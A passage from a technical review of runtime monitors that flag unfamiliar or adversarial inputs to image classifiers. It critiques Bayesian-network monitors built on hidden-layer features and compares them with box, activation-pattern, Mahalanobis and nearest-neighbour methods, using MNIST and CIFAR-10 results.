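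The standard exact method, variable elimination, sums out one feature at a time and stores the intermediate results. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how densely the nodes are connected. In the Liverpool layout, every feature of one layer has an arrow to every feature of the next, so the method essentially has to go through every combination of feature values in two neighbouring layers. With ten intervals per feature, there are about a million combinations for three features per layer, 10¹⁰ for five and 10²⁰ for ten.

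The number of nodes matters much less if each has only a few arrows. Briglia and Mariani tested inference on artificial networks with sparse random arrows and up to 10,000 nodes, and chose queries about nodes that are especially hard to handle. The exact method in pgmpy answered every query but took tens of seconds for each on networks with 1,000 nodes or more. NBN's exact method, which runs on a graphics processor, took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds but ran out of memory on two of the five networks with 10,000 nodes. By contrast, neither program could handle 30 nodes in three fully connected layers of ten if each feature had ten intervals.

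Approximate methods avoid the exponential growth in computation. Likelihood weighting, for example, simulates values for the unobserved nodes and gives more weight to simulations that fit the observed values. It finished on the five largest networks, with errors only slightly above those of exact inference. The belief propagation method in pomegranate returned undefined probabilities at 100 and 1,000 nodes and exceeded the time limit at 10,000.

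Likelihood weighting works poorly when the observed values are improbable, because few simulations fit them. This makes it harder to use the Bayesian network to explain an alarm, since a flagged input is improbable by definition. Raising an alarm requires only the lookups, so these difficulties don't affect ordinary monitoring.

### Storing only the entries that occurred

A program can list only the combinations that occurred in training, with their counts, instead of reserving space for every possible entry. It treats all other counts as zero. With 20,000 training inputs, the list for one table has at most 20,000 items, even with ten parents and ten intervals. The list gives the same probabilities as the full table, provided the program also stores the row counts so that it can distinguish a zero in a row that occurred in training from a zero in a row that didn't.

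This solves the memory problem but adds no data. With ten parents and ten intervals, almost every training input could easily be the only one in its table entry. The Good–Turing estimate would then be close to 100%, and the monitor would flag nearly every new picture.

### Fewer parents

If each feature has ten intervals and depends on only two features of the preceding layer, its table has 1,000 entries, however many features that layer has. The average row then has 200 training inputs instead of 20. To choose the two parents, a developer can compute how much information each pair gives about the child, which means checking 45 pairs in a layer with ten features.

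Under the zero rule, a smaller table never flags an input that the full table would pass. If an interval never occurred with a certain pair of parent intervals, it also never occurred with that pair and any third parent interval. Removing parents therefore reduces false alarms, but it lets through inputs that are unusual only in the combination of all three parents.

Alshareef recommends this remedy for the label node, which would leave only the features of the deepest chosen layer as its parents. With five such features and five intervals each, the node's table has 31,250 entries. In this version, none of the predicted labels changed when she moved a feature of an earlier layer to a neighbouring interval. Because no arrows run from the earlier layers to the label node, their features have no influence on the label once the deepest features are known.

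### Learning which arrows to keep

A structure-learning program can also select which arrows between layers to keep. With 20,000 training inputs, the Bayesian information criterion applies a penalty of about 5 for each free number in a table. If each feature has ten intervals, adding a third parent to a feature that already has two creates 8,100 more free numbers, which increases the penalty by about 40,000, or 2.0 per training input.

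With ten intervals, a parent can add at most 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the log-probability per input. A third parent would add that much only if it completely determined the child's interval and the other two gave no information about it. The criterion would therefore almost never accept the full Liverpool graph with ten intervals. With five, the penalty is only 0.1 per input and the maximum gain is 1.6, so a third parent could easily add more than the penalty.

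However, the criterion rewards fit to the bulk of the data, while a monitor depends on rare combinations. Suppose two features with ten intervals each are independent, except that one combination never occurs. If they were fully independent, that combination would occur about once in 1,000 inputs, or about 20 times in training. The chance of seeing no cases by luck is about one in 500 million, so the zero is almost certainly real. But an arrow between the two features would raise the log-probability by only about 20, against a penalty of about 400. The program would therefore leave the arrow out, and the monitor would lose the zero.

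### Tree-shaped tables

Many rows of a table may be nearly identical. If a child has the same probabilities whenever its first parent is in the lowest interval, whatever the values of the other two parents, one row can replace 100. A decision tree can store such a table. It branches on one parent at a time, stops when further branching makes no clear difference, and holds one set of probabilities at each end point.

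The merged row pools the inputs of all 100 original rows, perhaps 2,000 instead of 20, so its probabilities are far more reliable. But merging also absorbs empty rows, so a parent combination that never occurred in training gets the probabilities of combinations that did, and the monitor no longer flags it as unusual. Keeping a separate list of the parent combinations seen in training would let the monitor flag new ones again, but it would also bring back the false alarms they cause.

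### Pseudo-counts in large tables

Pseudo-counts replace the zeros in sparse rows with positive probabilities, but in large tables they can easily outweigh the data. With ten intervals, a pseudo-count of 1 adds ten imaginary inputs to each row. In a row with 20 training inputs, the probability of an interval with 15 of them then drops from 0.75 to 16/30, or 0.53. With five parents, the table has a million imaginary inputs and only 20,000 real ones. A pseudo-count of 1/*m* is safer because it adds only one imaginary input per row.

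Smoothing improves accuracy only modestly when there is plenty of data. In Briglia and Mariani's test with 50 nodes, it reduced the error of the tables by about 13% with 4,096 training inputs but by only about 1% with 65,536. They measured how well the tables recover the true probabilities, not how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Continuous densities

A developer can also drop the intervals and describe each feature by a formula. In a linear-Gaussian model, the child's average is a weighted sum of its parents' values plus a constant, and its spread is the same whatever those values are. This takes *p* + 2 numbers for a feature with *p* parents, or 12 for ten parents, while a table with ten intervals per feature would have 10¹¹ entries.

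The formula may be wrong, and more data won't fix that. On networks whose features did not follow Gaussian distributions, Briglia and Mariani's linear-Gaussian models fitted new data no better with 65,536 training inputs than with 4,096. A mixture density network, a small neural network that turns the parents' values into a blend of several Gaussians, already fitted better with 4,096. Training was slow and exceeded the 20-minute limit with 65,536 inputs and 50 nodes, though nine nodes should take much less time.

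A flexible density of this kind has no exact zeros, so the monitor is no longer guaranteed never to flag an input used to build it. It also repeats the original problem, in which the classifier returns a confident label for an unfamiliar picture. When the parents' values are unlike anything in training, the mixture density network still returns a confident-looking distribution for the child, whereas a table would have an empty row.

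## What the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show

The Liverpool group used the Bayesian network to generate test pictures, to measure how attacks change its probabilities, and to predict labels. None of these experiments measured how often the monitor flags ordinary or unfamiliar pictures. Some of the results are still relevant to that question, and one gives a rough upper limit on what the zero rule could have caught.

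### Test generation in 2021

The 2021 paper proposes the monitor but evaluates only the test generator, which constructs pictures that a set of test inputs lacks. To find out what is missing, Berthier and colleagues fill the probability tables with the test inputs and compute two coverage measures:

- Feature coverage is the share of a feature's intervals that have at least a small probability ε, averaged over all features.
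- Feature-dependence coverage is the share of conditional table entries that are at least ε, averaged over the features with parents. Entries for an interval that is rare overall count as covered, because feature coverage already penalises them.

The combined score is the product of feature coverage and feature-dependence coverage. Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the worked example were test inputs and ε were 0.01. Every interval is common enough, so feature coverage is 100%. Five of the eight entries in each conditional table reach 0.01, so feature-dependence coverage is 62.5%. But if the software fills the empty HL row of each table with 0.5, feature-dependence coverage rises to 87.5%, and a parent combination that no test input produced appears fully covered.

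The experiments covered the two dense layers of two small digit classifiers, one of which had a pooling layer. Each run started with 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified pictures and lasted at most 100 steps. In each step, the generator chose an interval or combination that the current tests missed and tried to construct a picture that covered it. Berthier and colleagues plot 360 runs for feature coverage and 360 for feature-dependence coverage.

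In the first group, between 10% and 60% of the steps produced a new test picture. Coverage rose in jumps separated by long plateaus, because a picture that comes closer to an interval without reaching it does not increase coverage. Many runs in the second group stopped early, either because feature-dependence coverage had reached 100% while some intervals were still uncovered, or because the generator had tried every available pair of target and starting picture.

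Some of the new pictures were adversarial, meaning that the network labelled them differently from the starting picture even though they were close enough to it that the label should have stayed the same. Most of these appeared within the first 30 to 40 steps, and most came from runs that used extended intervals. Berthier and colleagues take this as a sign that empty intervals are a good place to look for corner cases.

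This would be encouraging for a monitor if the adversarial pictures fell in the extended intervals, where the zero rule raises an alarm. But the finding concerns the settings of each run, and the generator often missed its target, so the settings don't show where the pictures landed. The paper doesn't report how many of the adversarial pictures fell in an extended interval. Runs with extended intervals also had more gaps to aim at, which may have given them more chances to produce an adversarial picture. Settling this would require comparing the classifier's error rate inside and outside the training range.

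### Six attacks in 2022

Alshareef and colleagues came closer to testing the monitor. Their neural networks labelled 99.38% of MNIST and 81.00% of CIFAR-10 validation pictures correctly. The Bayesian networks were the ones described earlier, with three features from each of three layers and five or ten intervals per feature. For each dataset, six attacks produced altered versions of 10,000 test pictures:

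| Attack | How it alters a picture | Stated limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | One step that increases the classifier's error | 0.1 per pixel value |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD), two versions | Many small steps of the same kind | 0.1 per pixel value, or a Euclidean length of 10 |
| Carlini–Wagner, two versions | A search for a very small change that produces a wrong label | 0.1 per pixel value in one version |
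| DeepFool | Repeated steps towards the nearest boundary between labels | None |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 2.8. A limit of 10 on this length therefore allows changes that are easy to see.

The researchers then measured the distance between two lists of joint probabilities, one for the clean pictures and one for the altered ones. They report a shift for every attack except Carlini–Wagner, which some combinations of settings and distance measure missed. This is plausible because Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that fools the network, which may leave most features in their original intervals. The exception is also unwelcome because such an attack can be the most successful.

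As noted earlier, the choice of intervals affected these distances, but the extraction method hardly did. On CIFAR-10, for example, the Euclidean distance showed the shift with five equal-width intervals. But part of this difference is built into the measure. With ten equal-count intervals, each of the three first-layer features contributes a factor of about 0.1, so no picture within the training range can have a joint probability much above 0.001. Even if every one of the 10,000 probabilities changed by that much, the Euclidean distance would be only

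√(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1

With five equal-count intervals, the limit is 0.8. Equal-width intervals have no such limit, because one of them may hold most of the data. A small Euclidean distance for ten equal-count intervals therefore doesn't show that the Bayesian network missed the attack. The cosine and correlation distances are fairer for this comparison, because they stay the same when all the probabilities are multiplied by a constant.

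The agreement between the study's ten distances is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they amount to only six for a given Bayesian network. The mean absolute error is the sum of absolute differences divided by the number of pictures. The mean squared error and its root can be calculated from the Euclidean distance and the number of pictures. The "anti-fit divergence" is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the reference probabilities.

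### The missing control

The 2022 paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to add random noise with the same limit per pixel as the attacks and compute the same distances. The distance between a list and itself is zero, and almost any change to the pictures will make it positive, so a positive distance alone doesn't show that the Bayesian network responds to anything specific about adversarial pictures. If noise produced distances as large as the attacks did, the probabilities would merely be sensitive to small changes in general, and a monitor built on them might raise many false alarms when a camera gets slightly noisier.

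This matters especially for MNIST, where the attacks may rarely have fooled the classifier. Alshareef used the same neural network in her thesis and reports an accuracy of 92.67% after FGSM, 91.87% after PGD with the Euclidean limit and 89.39% after DeepFool. If the 2022 attacks had similar success, around nine in ten altered digits were still classified correctly, and the measured distances would come mainly from pictures that didn't fool the classifier. This concern doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where the same three attacks cut accuracy from about 81% to between 20% and 23%.

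As a check, Alshareef shifted features at random ten times and confirmed that the distance between the first and second half of the resulting probabilities was close to zero. Both halves came from the same training pictures with the same kind of shift, so the check shows that ten repetitions give stable results, but not what a harmless change to the pictures would do.

### Why a distance is not a detection rate

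These distances compare each picture with its own unaltered version, which a monitor never sees, and this can make a useless monitor look good.

Suppose that 5,000 of the clean pictures have a joint probability of 0.01 and the other 5,000 have 0.001, and that an attack gives each picture the other value. Between the lists of clean and attacked probabilities, the Euclidean distance is then 0.9, the cosine distance is 0.8, and the correlation distance is 2, its maximum. But half of the attacked pictures still have 0.01 and half have 0.001, so any threshold flags the same share of clean and attacked pictures, and the monitor does no better than guessing.

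Detection can also be perfect when the Euclidean distance is tiny. If every clean picture has probability 0.000001 and every attacked one has probability zero, the distance is only 0.0001, but the zero rule catches every attacked picture with no false alarms. Alarms depend on small probabilities, which affect the Euclidean distance much less than large ones do.

Counting how many clean and how many attacked pictures fall below a threshold would give a detection rate for the same experiment, but the 2022 paper doesn't report these counts.

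### Shifting one feature at a time

The experiment in which Alshareef and colleagues shifted one feature and refitted the tables has a similar problem of interpretation. It used two features from each of three layers, which gives 36 pairs of a shifted feature and a refitted table. The change is exactly zero in 22 of these pairs, and the Bayesian network's arrows alone are enough to predict all 22.

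The researchers were surprised by the zeros for third-layer tables when first-layer features were shifted. As explained earlier, refitting makes these zeros inevitable. In the thesis, Alshareef no longer calls the result surprising and attributes it to the neural network, where each layer is influenced only by the one before. This doesn't explain the zeros, because a change to the first layer passes through the second and usually reaches the third.

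The Bayesian network can represent such an indirect effect, but computing it requires inference. For example, if each layer has one feature, *f*, *g* and *h*, then *g* might be high with probability 0.9 when *f* is high and 0.1 when *f* is low, with *h* depending on *g* in the same way. Moving *f* from low to high then raises the probability of a high *h* from 0.18 to 0.82, although the table for *h* does not change.

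### Feature importance

The researchers use the same kind of shift to give each feature an importance weight, but this time they keep the tables fixed. They shift one feature of every training input, recompute the joint probabilities and measure their distance *d* from the original ones. A larger *d* means the feature is more important.

In 2022 they converted distances into weights with the softmax function:

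weight of *f* = exp(*d* of *f*) / sum of exp(*d*) over all features

In an example with six features, the correlation distances ran from 0.142 to 0.448 and the weights from 0.141 to 0.192. The softmax formula has a serious flaw because its weights depend on the units of the distance. For the same six features, the sums of absolute differences ran from 150 to 360. Softmax would give practically all the weight to the feature with 360, because the next largest sum is 340 and exp(20) is about 485 million. The mean absolute error is the same sum divided by the number of inputs, but its values are all below 0.001, so each feature would get a weight of almost exactly one sixth.

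In her thesis, Alshareef replaced the softmax formula with one that divides each distance by the sum of all distances, which removes the problem. The worked example in the thesis still shows the old softmax weights. With nine features, equal weights would be 0.111 each. Under the correlation distance, the weights range from 0.080 to 0.154 for MNIST and from 0.062 to 0.148 for CIFAR-10. Under the sum of absolute differences, they range from 0.096 to 0.128 for both. The most important feature for MNIST belongs to the first, second or third chosen layer, depending on which distance is used. No feature clearly dominates, and the ranking is too unstable to justify dropping features from a monitor.

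The weights measure how much the joint probability changes when a feature is shifted, which may differ from the feature's influence on the classifier's label. Alshareef therefore also proposes counting how many predicted labels change when a feature is shifted.

In *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues used the distance-based weights to steer test generation towards important features. They ran the generator for up to 100 steps on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and the clothing collection Fashion-MNIST. With the original, unweighted measures, 254 of 256 runs fell short of full coverage. The weighted version reached higher scores, but the two are not strictly comparable because the unweighted combined score is a product, while the weighted one can be an average for each feature. A test set with 80% feature coverage and 60% dependence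 coverage would score 48% as a product and 70% as an average. In one Fashion-MNIST example, where both versions measured feature coverage alone, the weighted version reached three missing intervals and the unweighted one reached two. These results concern the choice of test inputs and add no evidence about run-time alarms.

### Predicting labels

Alshareef also used the label node described earlier to turn the Bayesian network into a classifier. In her first experiment, only the features of the deepest chosen layer were parents of this node. With all features known, prediction is then a table lookup. The Bayesian network finds the row for the picture's intervals and returns the label that was most common there in training. Each feature had five intervals, and the attacked pictures came from FGSM:

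| Classifier | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 97.78% | 60.45% | 89.03% | 45.13% |
| Bayesian network, 3 features per layer | 82.91% | 56.70% | 71.49% | 44.34% |
| Bayesian network, 4 features per layer | 91.66% | 61.53% | 78.16% | 46.65% |
| Bayesian network, 5 features per layer | 97.67% | 63.83% | 87.98% | 47.89% |

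With five features, the Bayesian network nearly matched the neural network on clean pictures. These five coarse numbers from a late layer evidently preserve most of what distinguishes one digit from another. They may not preserve what distinguishes a digit from a letter, since the neural network wasn't trained to tell them apart. The result also provides little information about the earlier layers, which don't influence the label in this design.

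The drop from five features to three is worrying for a monitor because the 2022 study used three per layer. Those three features lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, so they fail to separate many digits from one another. They could easily fail to separate an unfamiliar picture from a digit too.

In the second experiment, all features were parents of the label node. Alshareef used the two larger neural networks from the 2022 study, and three attacks:

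| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural network | 99.38% | 92.67% | 91.87% | 89.39% |
| MNIST, 6 features, 3 intervals | 74.78% | 70.88% | 72.17% | 69.08% |
| MNIST, 6 features, 4 intervals | 82.55% | 71.86% | 77.59% | 77.86% |
| MNIST, 9 features, 3 intervals | 84.45% | 76.92% | 78.96% | 79.27% |
| MNIST, 9 features, 4 intervals | 93.08% | 84.51% | 87.32% | 87.60% |
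| CIFAR-10, neural network | 81.04% | 22.02% | 19.80% | 22.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 features, 3 intervals | 39.59% | 23.87% | 28.47% | 29.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 features, 4 intervals | 49.16% | 24.55% | 30.04% | 33.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 features, 3 intervals | 51.92% | 27.10% | 35.46% | 38.22% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 features, 4 intervals | 63.02% | 30.50% | 39.07% | 40.25% |

Accuracy rose with both the number of features and the number of intervals. The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker, and Alshareef points out that the Bayesian network ignores about 12 of the neural network's layers. She also cites the lack of computing power and notes that the label table needs a large dataset to give precise probabilities.

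Alshareef concludes that the Bayesian network is more robust to attacks than the neural network. The accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 support this, but on MNIST the neural network remained more accurate under all three attacks in the second experiment. The comparison also favours the Bayesian network, because the attacks targeted the neural network. A fair test would include attacks designed to change the Bayesian network's label.

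Robust labels might be a bad sign for detection. If a small change to an input leaves every feature in its old interval, the predicted label stays correct, but the joint probability also stays the same, so the monitor can't flag the change.

### A limit on what the zero rule could catch

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate that the thesis doesn't include. If the zero rule flags a picture, then by the lemma of the 2021 paper, no training input used to fill the tables had the same combination of nine features. If the label node has all nine features as parents and its table is filled from the same training inputs, its row for this picture is empty, so the predicted label can only be a guess.

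With ten labels, a guess is right about one time in ten. Let *u* be the share of pictures with an unseen combination and *A* the accuracy. Even if the Bayesian network labels all other pictures correctly, *A* can't exceed (1 − *u*) + 0.1*u*. Therefore

*u* ≤ (1 − *A*) / 0.9

and the zero rule flags at most this share. For MNIST with nine features and four intervals, the results are:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Largest share the zero rule could flag |
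|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.08% | 7.7% |
| FGSM | 84.51% | 17.2% |
| PGD | 87.32% | 14.1% |
| DeepFool | 87.60% | 13.8% |

The true shares are probably lower, because many wrong labels will have come from rows that did contain training inputs. At this setting, the zero rule would therefore have missed more than four in five of the attacked digits. This is less serious than it sounds, because the neural network still labelled most of these digits correctly. The CIFAR-10 limits, 41% for clean pictures and between 66% and 77% for attacked ones, are too loose to be informative.

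The estimate assumes that guesses are right one time in ten, and it applies only to four equal-width intervals. More intervals would create more zeros for both clean and attacked pictures. A threshold on low probabilities could also catch pictures that the zero rule passes.

### A test for the monitor

None of the experiments above runs a classifier on images from a different dataset, which is the most direct test of an out-of-distribution monitor. This test would have been easy to add, because the thesis includes classifiers for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images are the same size. The digit classifier could have been run on the clothing images, and vice versa.

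To test the monitor, a developer should start with held-out pictures, using half to set the threshold and the other half to measure the false-alarm rate. The unfamiliar pictures should come from several collections of varying difficulty. For a digit classifier, these could be handwritten letters, clothing, random noise, and digits with blur or fog. Letters are the hardest and most informative because they consist of the same kinds of strokes as digits. All the pictures need the same size, contrast and background as the training data. Otherwise the monitor may merely detect a difference in resizing.

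The shares of ordinary and foreign pictures that the zero rule flags are enough to describe its performance. For a score with a threshold, the AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It counts a tie between an ordinary and a foreign picture as half a correct ranking, which matters here because many pictures may share a probability of zero.

The AUROC should appear together with the false-positive rate at 95% detection. To find this rate, the developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 95% of the foreign pictures and then counts how many ordinary ones it flags. (Many papers use the name for the opposite calculation, in which 95% of ordinary pictures pass and one counts the foreign pictures that pass with them. The two numbers can differ a lot, so it is important to say which one is meant.)

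Suppose that 5% of ordinary pictures and 60% of foreign ones have probability zero, and that the remaining probabilities have the same distribution in both groups. The AUROC is then

0.95 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.775

The first term covers pairs in which only the foreign picture has probability zero, and the second covers ties and pairs ranked no better than chance. A single summary number would not show how sharply false alarms rise as the monitor catches more foreign pictures. To catch 95% of them, it would have to flag 88% of the ordinary pictures. But the zero rule catches 60% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which could be useful as one warning among several.

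The developer should then run the same test on two simpler monitors. The first is the classifier's own confidence. With both monitors set to the same false-alarm rate, the developer can count the foreign pictures that the Bayesian network catches and confidence misses. The second monitor uses the same features and intervals but no arrows, so it checks each feature separately. If it does as well as the Bayesian network, checking for unusual combinations adds nothing and the conditional tables are unnecessary. For attacked pictures, the test should also include the random-noise control.

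Finally, the developer should repeat the whole test with different numbers of intervals, such as three, four, five and ten, with both equal-width and equal-count intervals, and with several retrained classifiers. More intervals tend to raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so settings are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. With this many settings, one may do well on a particular collection by luck. The developer should therefore choose the setting using one foreign collection and report its results on the others.

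## How it compares with other monitors of hidden activations

Several other monitors compare a new input's activations with those of the training data. Some store the regions that the training activations occupied, while others measure the new input's distance from those activations. Most have stronger published evidence than the Bayesian network, but few check how the activations of one layer relate to those of another.

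### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce the output of each neuron in a late ReLU layer to one bit, 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. For each class, the monitor stores the bit patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. It raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs in more than γ bits from every stored pattern of the predicted class. The developer chooses γ using labelled validation images.

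This gives every neuron two intervals with a boundary at zero. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also allows other boundaries, such as the neuron's average value. Because the monitor stores whole patterns, it works without the assumption that neurons in a layer are independent. But with the boundary at zero, it records outputs of 0.1 and 50 identically.

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that saves space by merging parts that many bit strings share. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For wider layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the score of the class in question.

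They tested a digit classifier with an error rate of 1.19% on validation images, monitoring a layer of 40 neurons. The last column below follows from the other figures:

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images with a wrong label | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Even at γ = 2, about two in three alarms were for correctly classified digits, and the monitor missed five in six errors. For stop signs at γ = 3, 54.54% of flagged images were misclassified. This figure may be very imprecise, because the published percentages would fit a sample of 240 images with only 11 alarms, six of them errors. Both experiments used ordinary validation images, so they don't show how well the monitor detects unfamiliar ones.

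### Boxes around each class

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores the smallest and largest training value of every neuron in a layer for each class. Each class's ranges form a box, which takes two numbers per neuron regardless of the number of training images. The monitor raises an alarm if a new input's activations fall outside the predicted class's box in any monitored layer.

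A box works like one ordinary interval per neuron with an extended interval on each side. The Liverpool monitor can apply the same check to its hidden features, but it has only about three features per layer. A box covers every neuron, so a neuron that was zero for all training images of a class sets off an alarm as soon as it becomes positive.

The main weakness of a box is that it can contain large empty areas. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class's activations into clusters and draw a box around each. They also tried octagons, which add limits on the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. On MNIST, boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The extra layers gave boxes an advantage in this comparison. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution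 Boxes* (2021) also considered more complex shapes and chose boxes, partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to check.

For MNIST, clustering took about 160 seconds and building the boxes took another 8. Checking 10,000 test images took 2 seconds. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds for the same check with a single layer, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons in another network.

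Henzinger and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the classes in each of four datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs) and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. Unlike the Liverpool experiments, this tests detection directly. Monitoring more layers mainly increased the number of correct alarms, and confidence thresholds did poorly when the classifier knew only a few classes. But the unfamiliar images came from the same datasets as the familiar ones, so the results don't cover fog, noise or a different camera.

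Boxes need enough training images per class to keep false alarms low. With *n* training images per class and *d* neurons, the earlier estimate for extended intervals puts the false-alarm rate of a single box at no more than about

2*d* / (*n* + 1)

The limit is 1.3% for 40 neurons and 6,000 images, and 17% for 84 neurons and 1,000 images. Dividing the images among several clusters raises it further. This may explain why Henzinger and colleagues had trouble with the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class. For these signs, they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

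### Boxes around the inputs

A developer can also draw boxes in the input space, without using the neural network's activations. The developer scales each input variable so that its training values run from 0 to 1, then searches for large boxes that contain no training inputs. A new input is suspicious if it lies outside the range of the training data or well inside an empty box. To detect a distribution shift, the developer draws nested boxes that hold, for example, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training data. A chi-squared test can then show whether the share of recent inputs in each box has changed.

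These checks take only a few comparisons per variable and suit inputs with perhaps ten or twenty variables, such as sensor readings. They work poorly for photographs, where each pixel is a variable. If every pixel ranges from black to white in training, no new picture can fall outside those ranges.

Empty boxes can also be misleading. If every training input has at least one variable at 0 or 1, all the inputs lie on the surface of the unit cube. The largest empty box is then the entire interior, and the developer learns very little from it.

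### What a table linking two layers adds

Suppose half of a classifier's training sevens have a crossbar and half don't. Let *a* be an activation in an early layer and *b* one in a later layer. Both lie between 1 and 3 for plain sevens and between 7 and 9 for crossed ones. The Bayesian network divides each range at 5 and adds extended intervals. Three new pictures, all labelled 7 by the classifier, then give these results:

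| New picture | One box per layer | Two boxes per layer | Table linking the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 8 | Pass | Pass | Alarm |
| *a* = 5, *b* = 5 | Pass | Alarm | Pass |
| *a* = 12, *b* = 12 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The picture with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 looks like a plain seven in the early layer and a crossed seven in the later layer. Each value is ordinary, so separate boxes can't flag the picture even after clustering. The linked table has a zero entry for this combination because *b* was never high when *a* was low. The picture with *a* = 5 and *b* = 5 falls in a gap, but the table's intervals are too coarse to detect it. Four equal-width intervals would catch it.

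Joining the activations of both layers into one list before clustering would also detect the first picture, without a Bayesian network. One box would then span 1 to 3 in both values and the other 7 to 9 in both, so the picture would lie in neither. Henzinger and colleagues considered this but chose separate boxes for each layer. They argue that dependencies between layers matter less because of the network's hierarchical structure, and that longer lists make clustering harder.

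The disagreement between Henzinger and colleagues and Berthier and colleagues, whose method is built around such dependencies, is unresolved because neither group compared linked and separate checks. There is some reason to side with Henzinger and colleagues. In a sequential network, the early layer determines the later one, so *b* can be high while *a* is low only if other activations in the early layer are unusual too. Boxes around all the early neurons might detect this, although they would miss an unusual combination of individually ordinary values. The link is probably most useful to a monitor that keeps only a few features per layer and doesn't check those other activations.

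Another advantage of box and on/off monitors is that they take the predicted label into account. If the classifier labels an ordinary 3 as an 8, its activations may well lie outside the boxes for 8. The Liverpool monitor would accept the picture unless its Bayesian network included the label.

### Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian densities

A Mahalanobis monitor stores the average activations μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, usually shared by all classes. For a new input with activations *x*, it computes

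*D*(*x*) = √( (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) )

for every class and raises an alarm if the smallest distance exceeds a threshold. The inverse of Σ makes the distance large for small departures in directions where the training data hardly vary. In the earlier example with two strongly correlated neurons, where the single principal component missed the input (2, −2), the Mahalanobis distance is about 9.

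For a layer of 200 neurons and ten classes, the monitor stores about 42,000 numbers, and each check needs roughly as many multiplications. It assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average, but the sevens in the example above form two. If their values are spread evenly over the ranges and both layers go into one list, the picture with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 has a distance of about 7, while the one with two 5s has a distance of 0. The monitor would therefore rate the picture with two 5s as a typical seven, although no training seven is near it.

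*Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks through Statistical Inference on Latent Space* (Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, 2023) fits a Gaussian to each class in each hidden layer. The method converts the densities to confidence values between 0 and 1 and multiplies these across layers, assuming the layers are independent. The Bayesian network's linked tables avoid this assumption. In experiments with MNIST, one setting accepted 92.9% of correctly classified digits and rejected 76.1% of unfamiliar inputs. A stricter setting accepted 75.1% and rejected 97.0%. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, accepted 95.2% and rejected 51.7%. The acceptance rates differ, so these figures alone don't show which method is better.

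### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the activations of the training inputs and raises an alarm if a new input's activations are too far from the *k*th closest stored set. It doesn't assume that the activations form a particular shape, so it can detect inputs that fall in the gaps between groups. With the activations of both layers combined in one list, it would flag all three pictures of sevens in the table above.

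The drawback is that storage and search time grow with the training set. For 20,000 training images and 200 neurons, the monitor stores 4 million numbers, and a simple search needs about as many multiplications per input. The Liverpool monitor for the digit classifier needs about 17,500 multiplications. Approximate search can narrow the difference considerably. After an alarm, an operator can look at the nearest training images, which makes the alarm fairly easy to judge.

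Berthier and colleagues present their probability check as an alternative to methods that only measure geometric distance. Both approaches can detect an unusual relationship between activations in different layers, provided the distance is measured over several layers together. The Bayesian network has the advantage of storing this relationship in small tables, but it uses coarser features.

### Statistical tests across layers

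*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) also uses several layers. It finds a new input's nearest neighbours in each layer, using a labelled validation set, and tests whether one class is significantly closer than the others. It then averages the p-values across layers and doubles the average, which keeps the combined p-value valid even if the layers depend on each other. If no class has a low enough p-value, it does not label the input.

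The test compares classes with one another, so an input can pass if it is far from all of them but clearly closest to one. To prevent this, p-DkNN also rejects inputs that lie too far outside the convex hull of the predicted class's validation inputs (the smallest convex region that contains them). In an experiment with artificial data, only this check rejected inputs far beyond one of the classes.

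Dziedzic and colleagues compared p-DkNN with plain confidence and an earlier nearest-neighbour method, DkNN. They set the thresholds so that about 96% of ordinary digits, and about 90% of ordinary pictures for the other classifiers, would pass. The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that also passed, so lower is better:

| Classifier | Unfamiliar pictures | Confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
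| MNIST | Typeface letters | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Typeface letters | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
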